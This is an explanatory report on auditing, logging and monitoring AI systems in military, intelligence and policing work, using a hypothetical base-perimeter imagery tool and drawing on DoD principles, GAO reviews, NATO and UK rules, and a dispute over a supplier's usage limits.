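# Auditing and Monitoring AI Systems in Military, Intelligence and Policing Work

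## What auditability, logging and monitoring mean in security work

Armed forces, intelligence services, police and border agencies use AI to search imagery, match faces, sort messages and defend government networks. Auditing means using evidence to check whether such a system and the people who run it followed the rules that apply to them. Monitoring means measuring the system repeatedly while it is in use and responding when a measurement falls outside acceptable limits. Both depend on records, which the organisation being examined usually writes itself.

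The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence followed with principles for the intelligence agencies. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which offers guidance to the same departments, describes a gap between stating such goals and putting them into practice. It reports that there was no broadly directed standard, such as one endorsed by the Secretary of Defense, for building systems that match the principles.

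### One alert at a base perimeter

A constructed example helps distinguish the terms. Cameras around a military base produce 10,000 images a day, about one every nine seconds. An imagery tool built around a trained model scores each image for how likely it is to show an intruder. The tool raises an alert if the score is above a set level. An analyst then looks at the image, and the duty officer may send a patrol. The operator, here the base's security unit, states that "an analyst confirms every alert before a patrol is sent".

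That sentence could rest on a written principle, such as a standing order that a person must exercise judgement before anyone acts on a score. The Department of Defense principle that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" is of this kind. It could rest on a contract term, if the company that sold the tool licenses it only for use with human review. Or it could rest on a technical block, if the dispatch software refuses to issue a patrol order until an analyst has confirmed the alert. People call all three guardrails, but they fail in different ways. The standing order binds every officer on the base, but nothing happens at the moment an officer ignores it. The contract gives the supplier a remedy for a breach, but a supplier with no view of the base's network would struggle to learn of one. The block works even when nobody is watching, but it covers only orders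 that pass through the software, so a duty officer can bypass it by radio. Any of these guardrails becomes a verifiable control only when someone other than its owner can test its operation against evidence.

The operator's statement also covers only alerts, so an image that scores just below the threshold never reaches the analyst. If the threshold turns 2% of images into alerts, the analyst gets 200 a day, or one every seven minutes. If the threshold is lowered so that 5% become alerts, the analyst gets one every three minutes. The statement could be true at either setting, even though the lower threshold leaves the analyst less than half as much time to confirm each alert. Horvitz and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a value judgement because it trades missed detections against false ones, and they recommend that agencies document it.

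### Transparency, explainability and auditability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed, throughout its life, for compliance with ethical, legal and technical standards. It distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and from explainability, which means making the system's workings understandable to people. A system could have any one of these without the other two.

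Suppose the base gives a parliamentary committee the tool's design documents, a description of the training images and the alert threshold, but the software overwrites its alert history every night. The committee has transparency, but it can't find out whether an analyst confirmed any alerts last Tuesday or why the tool gave a particular score.

If the tool's design is secret, it could still outline the suspicious shape on the analyst's screen and label it "person, crouching, near fence". That is a form of explainability, and it may well help the analyst do the job. But if the outline disappears when the analyst closes the window, an outsider has nothing to inspect.

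In a final case, the design is secret and the tool produces a score with no reasons. But for each alert, the base stores the image, the model version, the analyst's identity and the times of confirmation and dispatch, and an inspector with the right clearance may read all of it. The inspector can use these records to test the operator's statement without knowing how the model arrives at a score. Verma and colleagues make the same point more generally, that a system can be auditable whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable.

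The separation is a little less clear in practice. Letting an inspector read the records is a disclosure, so auditability always involves some transparency, and Verma and colleagues count both transparency and explainability as contributors to an effective audit. What an audit requires also depends on the claim being checked. Checking that "an analyst confirms every alert" requires no view into the model, but checking that "the tool does not flag local farm workers more often than other people" requires at least a set of test images and someone who can run them.

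Definitions of auditability differ on who examines the system. Horvitz and colleagues call a system auditable if people can interrogate it and get information at each stage of its life to determine whether it complies with policy, standards or regulations. A security unit could meet that definition by interrogating its own tool. The definition in *Can AI be Auditable?* adds the word "independently", which is probably the harder requirement to meet in security work.

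### Why the model is too small a unit

Auditability is a property of the whole arrangement: model version, data, surrounding software, operators and procedures. The model could stay exactly the same for a year while other parts change. A software update might start marking alerts as confirmed if nobody answers within sixty seconds, and a staffing cut might leave one analyst watching two perimeters. New cameras might produce a kind of night image that was not in the training data, and a revised standing order might let the duty officer confirm alerts in the analyst's place. Each change affects whether the operator's statement is true or how much assurance it gives, and an auditor who examined only the model would find none of them.

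Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) based the idea of reviewability on this observation in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They took the idea from English administrative law, where officials have no general duty to give reasons. A court reviewing an official's decision mostly examines whether the process was correct, rather than the merits of the decision. Courts have held human decision-makers to account this way without a theory of how any official's mind works. Reviewability similarly requires technical and organisational records at every stage of a decision process involving a model, so that a reviewer can follow the whole process.

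The stages run from commissioning (defining the problem, assessing impact, procurement) through model building and decision-making to investigation. For the perimeter tool, the file would show why the base wanted it, which acceptance tests the contract set, who chose the threshold and why, what the analyst saw, and what happened to the people whom patrols stopped. Much of that information never passes through the tool's software, so no log will contain it. It usually goes missing because the people in charge don't think to record the organisational side, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity".

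They want records limited to information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and understandable to whoever is owed an account. An inspector who receives 10,000 scored images a day with no index may be worse off than one who receives the 200 alerts. A partial record can also mislead the inspector about where the fault lies.

Work on AI agents, systems that take actions through other software, also takes the deployed system as the unit. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats an agent's security as a property of the deployed system, not of the model alone. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a current draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers the documentation of datasets and models but leaves systems to future work. A base that followed the draft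 exactly could document its model fully without documenting the sixty-second rule.

Somebody has to arrange for each of these records to exist. The accounting scholar Michael Power has made this point about organisations since the 1990s. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) argues that organisations change themselves to become auditable, by creating control systems and reporting structures that an outsider can inspect, so audits do not simply check performance that already existed. On the base, this means personal logins instead of a shared account for the shift, an alert number that the dispatch software carries forward, synchronised clocks, and someone assigned to keep the files. All of this costs money before any auditor arrives. An operator who puts it off can truthfully say a year later that no evidence of a violation exists, because the records that might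 have shown one were never made.

Power also reviews the many complaints about auditing, including that it displaces an organisation's goals and puts process above ends. The perimeter tool is vulnerable to these problems. If analysts know that the inspector counts confirmations, they can click to confirm much faster than anyone can study an image. But Power doesn't conclude that auditing inevitably ruins what it measures. A value that doesn't appear in an organisation's accounts may carry little weight there, and an audit trail can make it visible and workable. Until the base records who confirmed what, an officer who wants a second analyst on the night shift has no figures to support the request.

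### Logs and audit records

A log is a time-ordered record of events that software writes as they happen. Engineers keep logs largely to find faults. The perimeter tool's log might contain these lines:

`02:14:07 alert 0417 score 0.87`
`02:14:31 alert 0417 confirmed`

An engineer can see from these lines that the tool is running, but they are of little help to an inspector testing the operator's statement. They do not identify the analyst, the model version or the threshold. They also do not show whether a person or a timeout set the status to "confirmed", and they do not link the alert to a patrol.

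An audit record is a log entry with a fixed format and protection against alteration, written so that a third party can reconstruct an action and the authority for it. For alert 0417, the record would hold a digital fingerprint of the image, the model version and threshold, the analyst's authenticated identity, the version of the standing order then in force, and the number of the patrol order that followed. Tallam, writing about agents in companies, insists that audit means producing evidence for an auditor, a regulator or an incident responder, and is more than logging with a compliance label. *Auditable Agents* (2026) derives a similar list from what a defensible finding has to state: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, which component or chain of components was responsible, and what guarantees the integrity of the record. If the base never stored one of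 these, the inspector can't recover it later.

It also matters who keeps the record. Suppose the patrol vehicle carries a tracker that the imagery tool does not control, and the tracker shows the vehicle leaving at 02:14:20, eleven seconds before the confirmation. Either the duty officer sent the patrol before the confirmation, or the two clocks disagree. The inspector can tell which only if someone had synchronised the clocks. If so, the tracker's record contradicts the operator's statement, which the tool's own log would not have done.

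Zhao gives a similar example, also hypothetical, in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The agent's log shows a user's confirmation in a chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval covering the email. Even complete records can't establish what the approver understood, just as no entry about alert 0417 can establish that the analyst really looked. Protecting a log also can't recover an event that nobody recorded.

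### Monitoring and audit

The security unit charts the share of alerts that its analysts reject as false. The share is usually about 60%, but in a foggy November it climbs to 85%. This exceeds the unit's own limit of 75%, so an engineer retests the model on fog images. This is an example of monitoring, which runs continuously, is usually done by the operator, and ends in a repair. Its main purpose is to detect drift, a change in inputs or performance after deployment that makes earlier test results unreliable.

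Verma and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. The inspector picks a month, takes the standing order as the criterion, collects every patrol order that followed an alert and checks whether an analyst gave confirmation before each one. The audit ends in a finding that all the patrol orders conform or that, say, four do not. Many organisations audit themselves, but outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results externally.

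A system can have good monitoring results and fail an audit, or pass an audit while performing badly. The rejection rate might stay at 60% all year while duty officers send patrols first and collect the confirmation afterwards. Or the inspector might find a confirmation before every patrol in a winter when the tool misses half of the people who cross the fence. The rejection chart wouldn't reveal those people either, because an intruder the tool misses produces no alert to reject. To measure the miss rate, the base would have to send its own people over the fence and count how many the tool detects.

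### What is different about security work

Most of this would also apply to a bank, but in security work classification reduces the number of people who may see the records. Cobbe and colleagues borrow from the political scientist Mark Bovens a list of groups to which an organisation may be accountable: elected representatives, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, and civil society. If the perimeter records are secret, civil society and most outside peers can't see them, and the other groups can do so only through members or staff with clearance. Horvitz and colleagues want agencies to share their documentation publicly "to the extent feasible", which in this setting could be very little.

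Many security systems also run on networks with no connection to the internet. The supplier can't observe its product in use, and corrections may have to wait until someone carries them in by hand. The logs stay on machines that the operator administers. Storing a copy with an outside party would help protect against tampering, but it requires a courier and a recipient with a security clearance.

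Adversaries could also use the records. An intruder who obtained the perimeter log would learn which camera does badly in fog, what score triggers an alert, how long a patrol takes to leave and which analyst confirms every alert at four in the morning. Nearly every field an auditor needs would also be useful to an attacker, so a security officer has a legitimate reason to keep fewer fields for a shorter time. That reason can also serve as an excuse to avoid scrutiny, and it is hard for outsiders to tell when it does.

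People affected by these systems often don't know that a system was involved. Someone the patrol stops outside the fence knows about the patrol but probably not about the score, and someone an intelligence tool adds to a watch list may not even know they are on it. This is a particular problem for reviewability, because judicial review normally begins when an affected person brings a case. In other fields, complaints help reveal errors with little effort. When nobody knows enough to complain, reviewers are likely to find mistakes only if the records are good and they check them without waiting for a complaint.

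People who accept all of this still disagree about what would make the operator's statement credible. Some think clear principles, testing before fielding and a commander who answers for the outcome are enough. Others think the companies supplying the AI should set limits on its use and enforce them through contracts and technical blocks. A third group thinks a guardrail counts only if there are records that could show it failing. A fourth thinks the law must require overseers independent of the operator to do the checking.

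## The view that principles, testing and command responsibility are enough

Armed forces controlled dangerous equipment long before they used AI. Commanders answer for what their units do, the law of war applies to every weapon, and engineers test equipment before troops depend on it. People who think these controls are enough for AI accept that a tool for analysing imagery, for example, could go wrong. But they think the chain of command is best placed to prevent that, and that outside checking would mostly add delay.

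### The case for internal control

Suppose the duty officer sends a patrol in response to alert 0417 and the patrol injures a farm worker. Investigators can identify who is responsible without understanding the model. The duty officer chose to send the patrol, the base commander issued the standing order and accepted the tool, and their superiors can discipline either of them. Under the law of war, commanders can even be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard gives commanders a strong reason to find out how their tools behave. An outside inspector has no comparable stake, and if the inspector's advice leaves a gap in the base's defenses, other people suffer the harm.

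The law of war also requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, to take precautions, and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. None of these rules depends on a particular technology, so a strike that a model suggested has to meet them like any other. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, started from a similar position when it drafted ethics principles for military AI in 2019. Its *AI Principles* points to some 40 years of earlier military AI, including rule-based expert systems, and places that work within the department's existing ethical frameworks.

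Testing is the part of the case that most engineers would find persuasive. Commanders have their own reasons to insist on trials, because a programme office that skips them risks giving soldiers something that doesn't work. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI." This argument is good for intruders whom the tool misses, because those errors harm the base directly, but weaker for farm workers whom the tool flags too often. A false alert wastes a patrol's time but may harm the worker much more, so the base could tolerate an error rate that the worker would not.

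Delaying a tool also carries risks. While the imagery tool waits for approval, people watch the cameras without it and miss intruders too, so the fair comparison is with a tired analyst. Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War), applied this argument to the whole department in a January 2026 speech. He said that the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. In AI research, "alignment" means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth had just been complaining about staffing and committee cycles, so he may partly have meant agreement among offices. On either reading, he was prepared to field systems with some problems unresolved.

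Hegseth's strategy calls for troops to receive the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems on the market, within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The article describes the strategy as partly a response to China's military build-up. It also quotes Emil Michael, a senior official, as saying that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential".

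Supporters of the strategy can reasonably argue for speed, because a tool protects nobody until it is used. But defenders of internal control also claim that the department turns its principles into requirements, tests systems against them, and gives commanders enough information to answer for the result. These factual claims can be checked against the standard set in the department's own documents.

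### Five principles and the word "auditable"

According to Department of Defense news coverage, the department adopted five AI principles in February 2020, based on the board's recommendations. Its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means that the department should take deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Reliable" means that systems should have well-defined uses and be tested throughout their lives, and "governable" means that the department should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

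The principle most relevant to auditing is "traceable". In *A Closer Look*, the Department of Defense promises to build and field AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of it and of how people develop and operate it, "including with transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

That promise is narrower than the word "auditable" suggests. It covers methods, data sources and design documents, which mostly exist by the time the imagery tool reaches the base. The sentence doesn't clearly require a record of alert 0417 or of the analyst who confirmed it. It also names no auditor, so the "relevant personnel" could all work in the security unit. And it requires only an "appropriate" understanding, so the people who apply the principle decide how much is enough.

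The Defense Innovation Board's draft said people should remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use. The department left out outcomes when it adopted the text. Military law may well cover them anyway, but the omission is awkward for a view that relies on commanders answering for results. The department also changed the traceability principle, which had called for understanding among "technical experts", to refer to "relevant personnel". This is arguably an improvement, since the new term can include the analyst who uses the system.

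The board also cautioned that some principles may override others, depending on context. That is sensible advice for an officer making a hard decision, but it is less helpful to an auditor, who may find a breach of one principle and then be told that another took priority. Without further rules, the principles guide judgement but don't settle whether a particular project complied.

### Tenets, a Pathway and a directive on weapons

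The department supplied some of those further rules in a May 2021 memorandum from Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks on putting the principles into practice. MeriTalk described it as a roadmap with specific steps. Its six tenets cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a wider "ecosystem" of partners, and the workforce.

Requirements validation is probably the tenet with the most practical effect. Before the department buys or builds a system, someone lists what it must do, and testers later check the system against that list. If the list for the imagery tool includes "detect 90% of people crossing the fence at night" but omits false alerts on farm workers, testers will measure the detection rate, but the tool can pass every test and still break the principle on bias. Under the trust tenet, testing should also include "real-time monitoring"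 once a system is in use.

It is less clear how binding the tenets are. Alissa Czyz directed the review of this work at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she told KJZZ, contrasting it with a department instruction. But she added that the department had signalled that people should implement it.

In 2022 the Department of Defense followed the memo with a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which uses firmer language. The Pathway states that the department's components (large units such as the Army or the Defense Intelligence Agency) "must ensure that their AI capabilities are in alignment" with the ethical principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the report from Czyz's review, explains that the plan divides the work into 64 lines of effort, each listed under a tenet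 and assigned to a named office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes guidance and policy for the whole department, while the components carry out their own lines of effort and find the people and money for them. One of the earliest tasks was for each component to designate or hire a lead for Responsible AI, the department's name for the programme.

This partly supplied the common standard that Horvitz and colleagues had found missing in 2021. According to GAO, the department argued in the Pathway that Responsible AI would speed adoption because trust overcomes hesitancy. In his speech, Hegseth treats safeguards and speed as competitors, but the department had spent the previous four years telling its staff that safeguards produced speed.

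Weapons fall under a stricter rule, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the department reissued in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve certain autonomous weapons before development starts, and senior officials must approve them again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

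This directive supports the internal view better than any of the department's other rules on AI. It gives named people a decision to make at a fixed point, and that decision should leave a written record. But it doesn't cover a tool that raises alerts for an analyst, because such a tool is not an autonomous weapon, even if an armed patrol responds to the alert. The Defense Innovation Board pointed out that AI and autonomy differ, and expected most AI systems to do work such as maintenance, logistics, medical aid and surveillance. Projects outside the directive's scope depend on the principles, the tenets and whatever their own component has added. The directive's reviewers also all belong to the department, so an approval shows outsiders that senior people accepted a weapon, but doesn't give them the evidence those people saw.

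### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth changed the emphasis at the start of 2026. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (Holland & Knight, 2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, lists three coordinated memoranda from 9 January and a speech three days later. The memorandum on AI strategy, sent to the Pentagon's senior leadership, combatant commanders and directors of defence agencies, announces the aim of "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026).

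The strategy also gives "Responsible AI" a new meaning. By GAO's account, the term now means using models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. Usage policies are the terms on which suppliers license their models. The change matters to the internal view because "responsible" described the conduct of the department's own people in 2020, while in this passage it describes the absence of a supplier's restrictions, with the law as the remaining limit.

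A defender would say this is consistent, because if existing law and accountable commanders are enough, a company's extra conditions are unnecessary and might fail at a bad moment. But without a supplier's limits, it matters more whether the internal ones work.

The strategy did not cancel the principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. But the strategy told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with its directives, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the detailed guidance could change. The strategy also calls for metrics on how new AI capabilities affect the mission, which could reveal failures if someone chooses to count them. A metric that counts only users or hours saved would not show that a camera misses people in fog.

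### NATO and the United Kingdom

Allied rules are similar but differ somewhat in how much they require. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its traceability principle refers to "review methodologies, sources, and procedures", while the American one refers to "auditable methodologies". The NATO principle allows verification at NATO or national level. Member states own most of the alliance's military equipment, so in practice each state largely checks itself.

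The British Ministry of Defence set out more detailed procedures in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. This Joint Service Publication, an internal rulebook, implements five ethical principles from 2022 and separates what teams must do from what they should do. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and projects with higher ethical risk need approval at a more senior level.

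That is more useful to an auditor than a statement of values, because whether an organisation appointed the officer has a yes-or-no answer, while whether personnel exercised appropriate care usually doesn't. But it is still an internal guardrail, because the ministry writes the rule, applies it and holds the evidence of compliance.

### How much of the plan the department carried out

GAO published its review of Responsible AI (GAO-27-107837) on 14 October 2026. It measured the department largely against its own plan, so the review is a fair test of internal control. The auditors looked at the central offices that run the programme and separately surveyed ten components about one AI use case each.

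The central findings are the firmer of the two sets because they rest on the department's records and on what CDAO officials told the auditors. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway. The department had therefore finished 35, or 55%, which is real progress. But the count treats all lines as equal, so missing monitoring tools would count the same as unfinished training courses.

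The Responsible AI Division, the part of the CDAO that runs the programme, was authorised to employ ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. An unsigned news report, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), adds that a 2023 memo authorised the ten posts and that one was for an AI ethicist. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the CDAO was restructuring. The department had moved the CDAO in August 2025, and its head now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary.

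With three people and 378 reported use cases, the division had one person for every 126. That ratio slightly overstates the problem, because components run their own projects and the division was never meant to inspect each one. Officials told GAO that the division was meant to speed adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", while also removing policy barriers. Leaving its posts vacant is therefore hard to defend as a way to speed adoption, since that was part of the division's job.

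The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet for at least seven months, from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times, officials told the auditors that other work had got in the way, including guidance on generative AI and a contribution to government-wide risk management. That work was worthwhile, and the explanation suggests the office was overstretched rather than indifferent.

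Officials from four components said that, during the council's absence, they ran into problems that collaboration would have eased. Bot Mutiny gives two examples from the report. Joint Staff officials struggled to coordinate work from the 2022 plan, and Air Force officials had trouble getting practices from other components while building their own governance structure. Components also interpreted the guidance differently, a problem the council might have settled, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

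This view faces a particular difficulty when the services interpret a tenet differently. The Army and the Navy could each truthfully report that they comply, but their reports could not be meaningfully combined. The council was where they could agree on a single interpretation. It has met again since August 2025 but still has no charter, so no document sets its members' duties or how often it meets. GAO warned that it could lapse again.

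### What ten project teams reported

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that respondents came from the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The use cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents, and KJZZ also mentions surveillance processing and tactical decision-making.

Some of the answers support the internal view. EconoTimes reports that every component had taken at least one step on governance for its project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Six respondents said that their offices had identified risks in operational use, which means those offices had at least looked for them. The four teams that had identified none may have had safer projects or looked less hard.

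Other answers fit the view poorly. Four of the ten respondents reported a mismatch between their project's requirements and the Responsible AI tenets. Press accounts differ on the extent of the mismatch. KJZZ reported that the requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which leaves room for some that were. EconoTimes reported that, according to respondents, no requirements matched the tenets, which is a stronger claim. Both versions have the same consequence, to different degrees. Testers check a system against its requirements, so they could test it thoroughly before fielding without ever checking a tenet that the requirements leave out.

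Seven of the ten respondents said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. This matters because the case for command responsibility depends on commanders having reason to know how their tools behave. If an imagery tool begins to fail in November fog, the commander can act on the failure only if someone notices it. If nobody has planned to measure the tool's performance, the commander remains formally responsible but may not learn of the failure until the tool misses an intruder.

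The survey has serious limits. The auditors cautioned that ten cases can't show how widely the findings apply, EconoTimes reports. Ten is under 3% of the 378 use cases that the department had reported by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true total was probably higher. The auditors did not choose the ten at random, and even in a random sample of that size, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%. Some projects were also at an early stage, Czyz told KJZZ, and may have lacked a monitoring plan because there was little to monitor yet.

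That last excuse is only partly convincing, because monitoring needs a baseline from testing, a way to get data off the system, and often the supplier's cooperation, all of which are easier to arrange before a project is finished. The answers also came from officials involved in the projects. People tend to describe their own work favourably, so the three admissions of ignorance are probably more reliable than the seven assurances.

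The survey took place almost entirely within the council's long gap and ended five months before the January 2026 strategy. It therefore gives a rough picture of the internal control system that Hegseth inherited and then tried to speed up, but it can't show what his changes did.

These findings also did not establish that an AI system had caused an unlawful attack or that a commander had escaped blame for one. A defender of internal control can fairly say that unfinished plans and missed meetings are administrative failures, and that soldiers can use a tool properly without a council in Washington. But the unfinished parts include some of the steps that were supposed to turn principles into practice. The "don't know" answers also became public because an outside auditor asked for them. The department may have known about them already, but it had not told the public.

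### Testing a product that someone else owns

The testing argument was easier to make when the department specified its own equipment and could take it apart. Much military AI now comes from companies, and the right to test it depends on the contract. Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force respondent to the survey said industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems.

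GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), a separate review, examined 13 purchases in detail. The Department of Defense made four, the Department of Homeland Security made four, and two civilian bodies made the other five. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Homeland Security is relevant here because its border officials make the same kind of claim to internal control, but without a military chain of command to support it.

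None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. The auditors cited contract terms on data rights and testing requirements as examples of what the agencies were failing to pass on. These terms determine whether the base can store its alerts in a form that others can read, and whether it can run its own fog images through the model. The review found that an office that had negotiated a good clause had no routine way of passing it to the next office, but it doesn't establish that the 44 contracts lacked such terms.

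The same review treats continuous monitoring as the fourth phase of an AI system's life, after design, development and deployment, and as part of overseeing a contractor once the contract is in force. It also describes agencies buying AI as a service, in which the supplier provides outputs continuously. Testing before fielding is harder to rely on under this arrangement, because the supplier can change the model afterwards. If the base accepts the imagery tool in March after careful trials and the supplier replaces the model in June, the trials no longer cover the version in use. The commander may not learn of the change unless the contract requires the supplier to announce it and lets the base test again. The review lists falling model performance among the concerns that lawmakers and others have raised about such purchases.

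The department has been slow to give its buyers common rules. GAO reported in June 2023 that many parts of the department were already acquiring, developing or using AI without department-wide guidance on acquiring it.

The problem is most acute for frontier models. After the department awarded large contracts for four of them, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO whether and how it had vetted the models for responsible operational use beforehand, and did not get a fully transparent answer. Proper tests could still have taken place between signing the contracts and fielding the models. But the 30-day rule leaves less time for them. Within a month of a model's public release, someone would have to install it on the right networks, test it for military tasks, and write down what it does badly. A team might manage that for a model that drafts routine documents, but it seems less likely for one that helps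 pick targets.

### Who is responsible, and who repairs the gaps

Command responsibility works best when everybody can name the commander, as they easily can for a patrol. Responsibility for the choice of an alert threshold, a supplier's update or a missing requirement is harder to assign, because it may lie with a programme office, a contracting officer, a component's Responsible AI lead or the CDAO. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the department "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

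The department's own Inspector General had found something similar. A DoD OIG release of November 2024 describes how delays in issuing foundational documents left the CDAO's role unclear to the rest of the department and caused confusion with the Chief Information Office. This supports the case for internal control, since an internal watchdog found and published the fault. By the time DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* governance and acquisition process came out, the Inspector General had also closed one of two recommendations, and the other had at least a proposed remedy.

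The department accepted both October 2026 recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. A representative of the auditors told KJZZ that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, and the Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked for a date. Eight days is too little time to fault the department for not having carried them out.

The department's record on earlier promises is a better indication, and it is mixed. In 2022 the department agreed to all seven recommendations in an earlier GAO report on its AI planning. According to GAO's tracking page, it has completed at least one of them, by setting up an annual review of its AI strategy. Another, to define who does what when components collaborate on AI, was still open in May 2026. The department only partly agreed to a later recommendation to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce.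 It promised to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to do the rest, but had sent GAO no further information by September 2025.

The auditors can't compel the department to do any of this, so in October 2026 they asked Congress to consider ordering it to carry out the older recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. Three senators had written on 21 September that agencies seemed to be putting adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times.

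## The view that suppliers should set and enforce limits

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth asked for models free of usage-policy constraints. Some people at AI companies think suppliers should set the limits on how their models are used, even by militaries, and enforce them by blocking forbidden uses or ending the service. In February, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist to limit military use of its Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

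### What the builder knows and can do

The company that trained a model knows things about it that a buyer's acceptance tests will probably miss. A supplier that trained the perimeter tool on very few night images knows this from the start, but the base may not find out until its first winter. This gap in knowledge is larger for a general-purpose model, which has more possible uses than any buyer could test.

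Dario Amodei, who runs the Claude developer Anthropic, applied this argument to weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He also wrote that the department had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability.

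His second restriction, on mass domestic surveillance, has a different basis. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thinks the law does not yet account for this capability. An AI company may well understand what its models make possible before legislators do. But its engineers have no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should accept, so the argument from expertise is weaker here than for weapons.

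A supplier can enforce its limits by training the model to refuse certain requests or by closing an account. It can also run classifiers, which are additional models that score requests and answers for signs of forbidden use and block whatever scores too high. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can use all of these methods, but one that hands a finished model to a classified network may keep almost none of them.

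### The case against a private veto

Unlike a company's managers, the president and the officials he appoints answer to voters and Congress for how the armed forces act. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed on whether refusing to supply a model for one purpose amounts to such a decision.

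The objection is also practical. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, described a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders indicated that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, and an officer facing incoming drones can't wait for that call. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records Michael's account, but notes no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) objects more broadly to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a mission-critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". A system that combined three companies' models would have to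 satisfy three usage policies, any of which might later change.

These are good reasons for the department to buy from another supplier. It was always free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But these reasons give much less support to the penalties that followed.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the defence department started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those two restrictions in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

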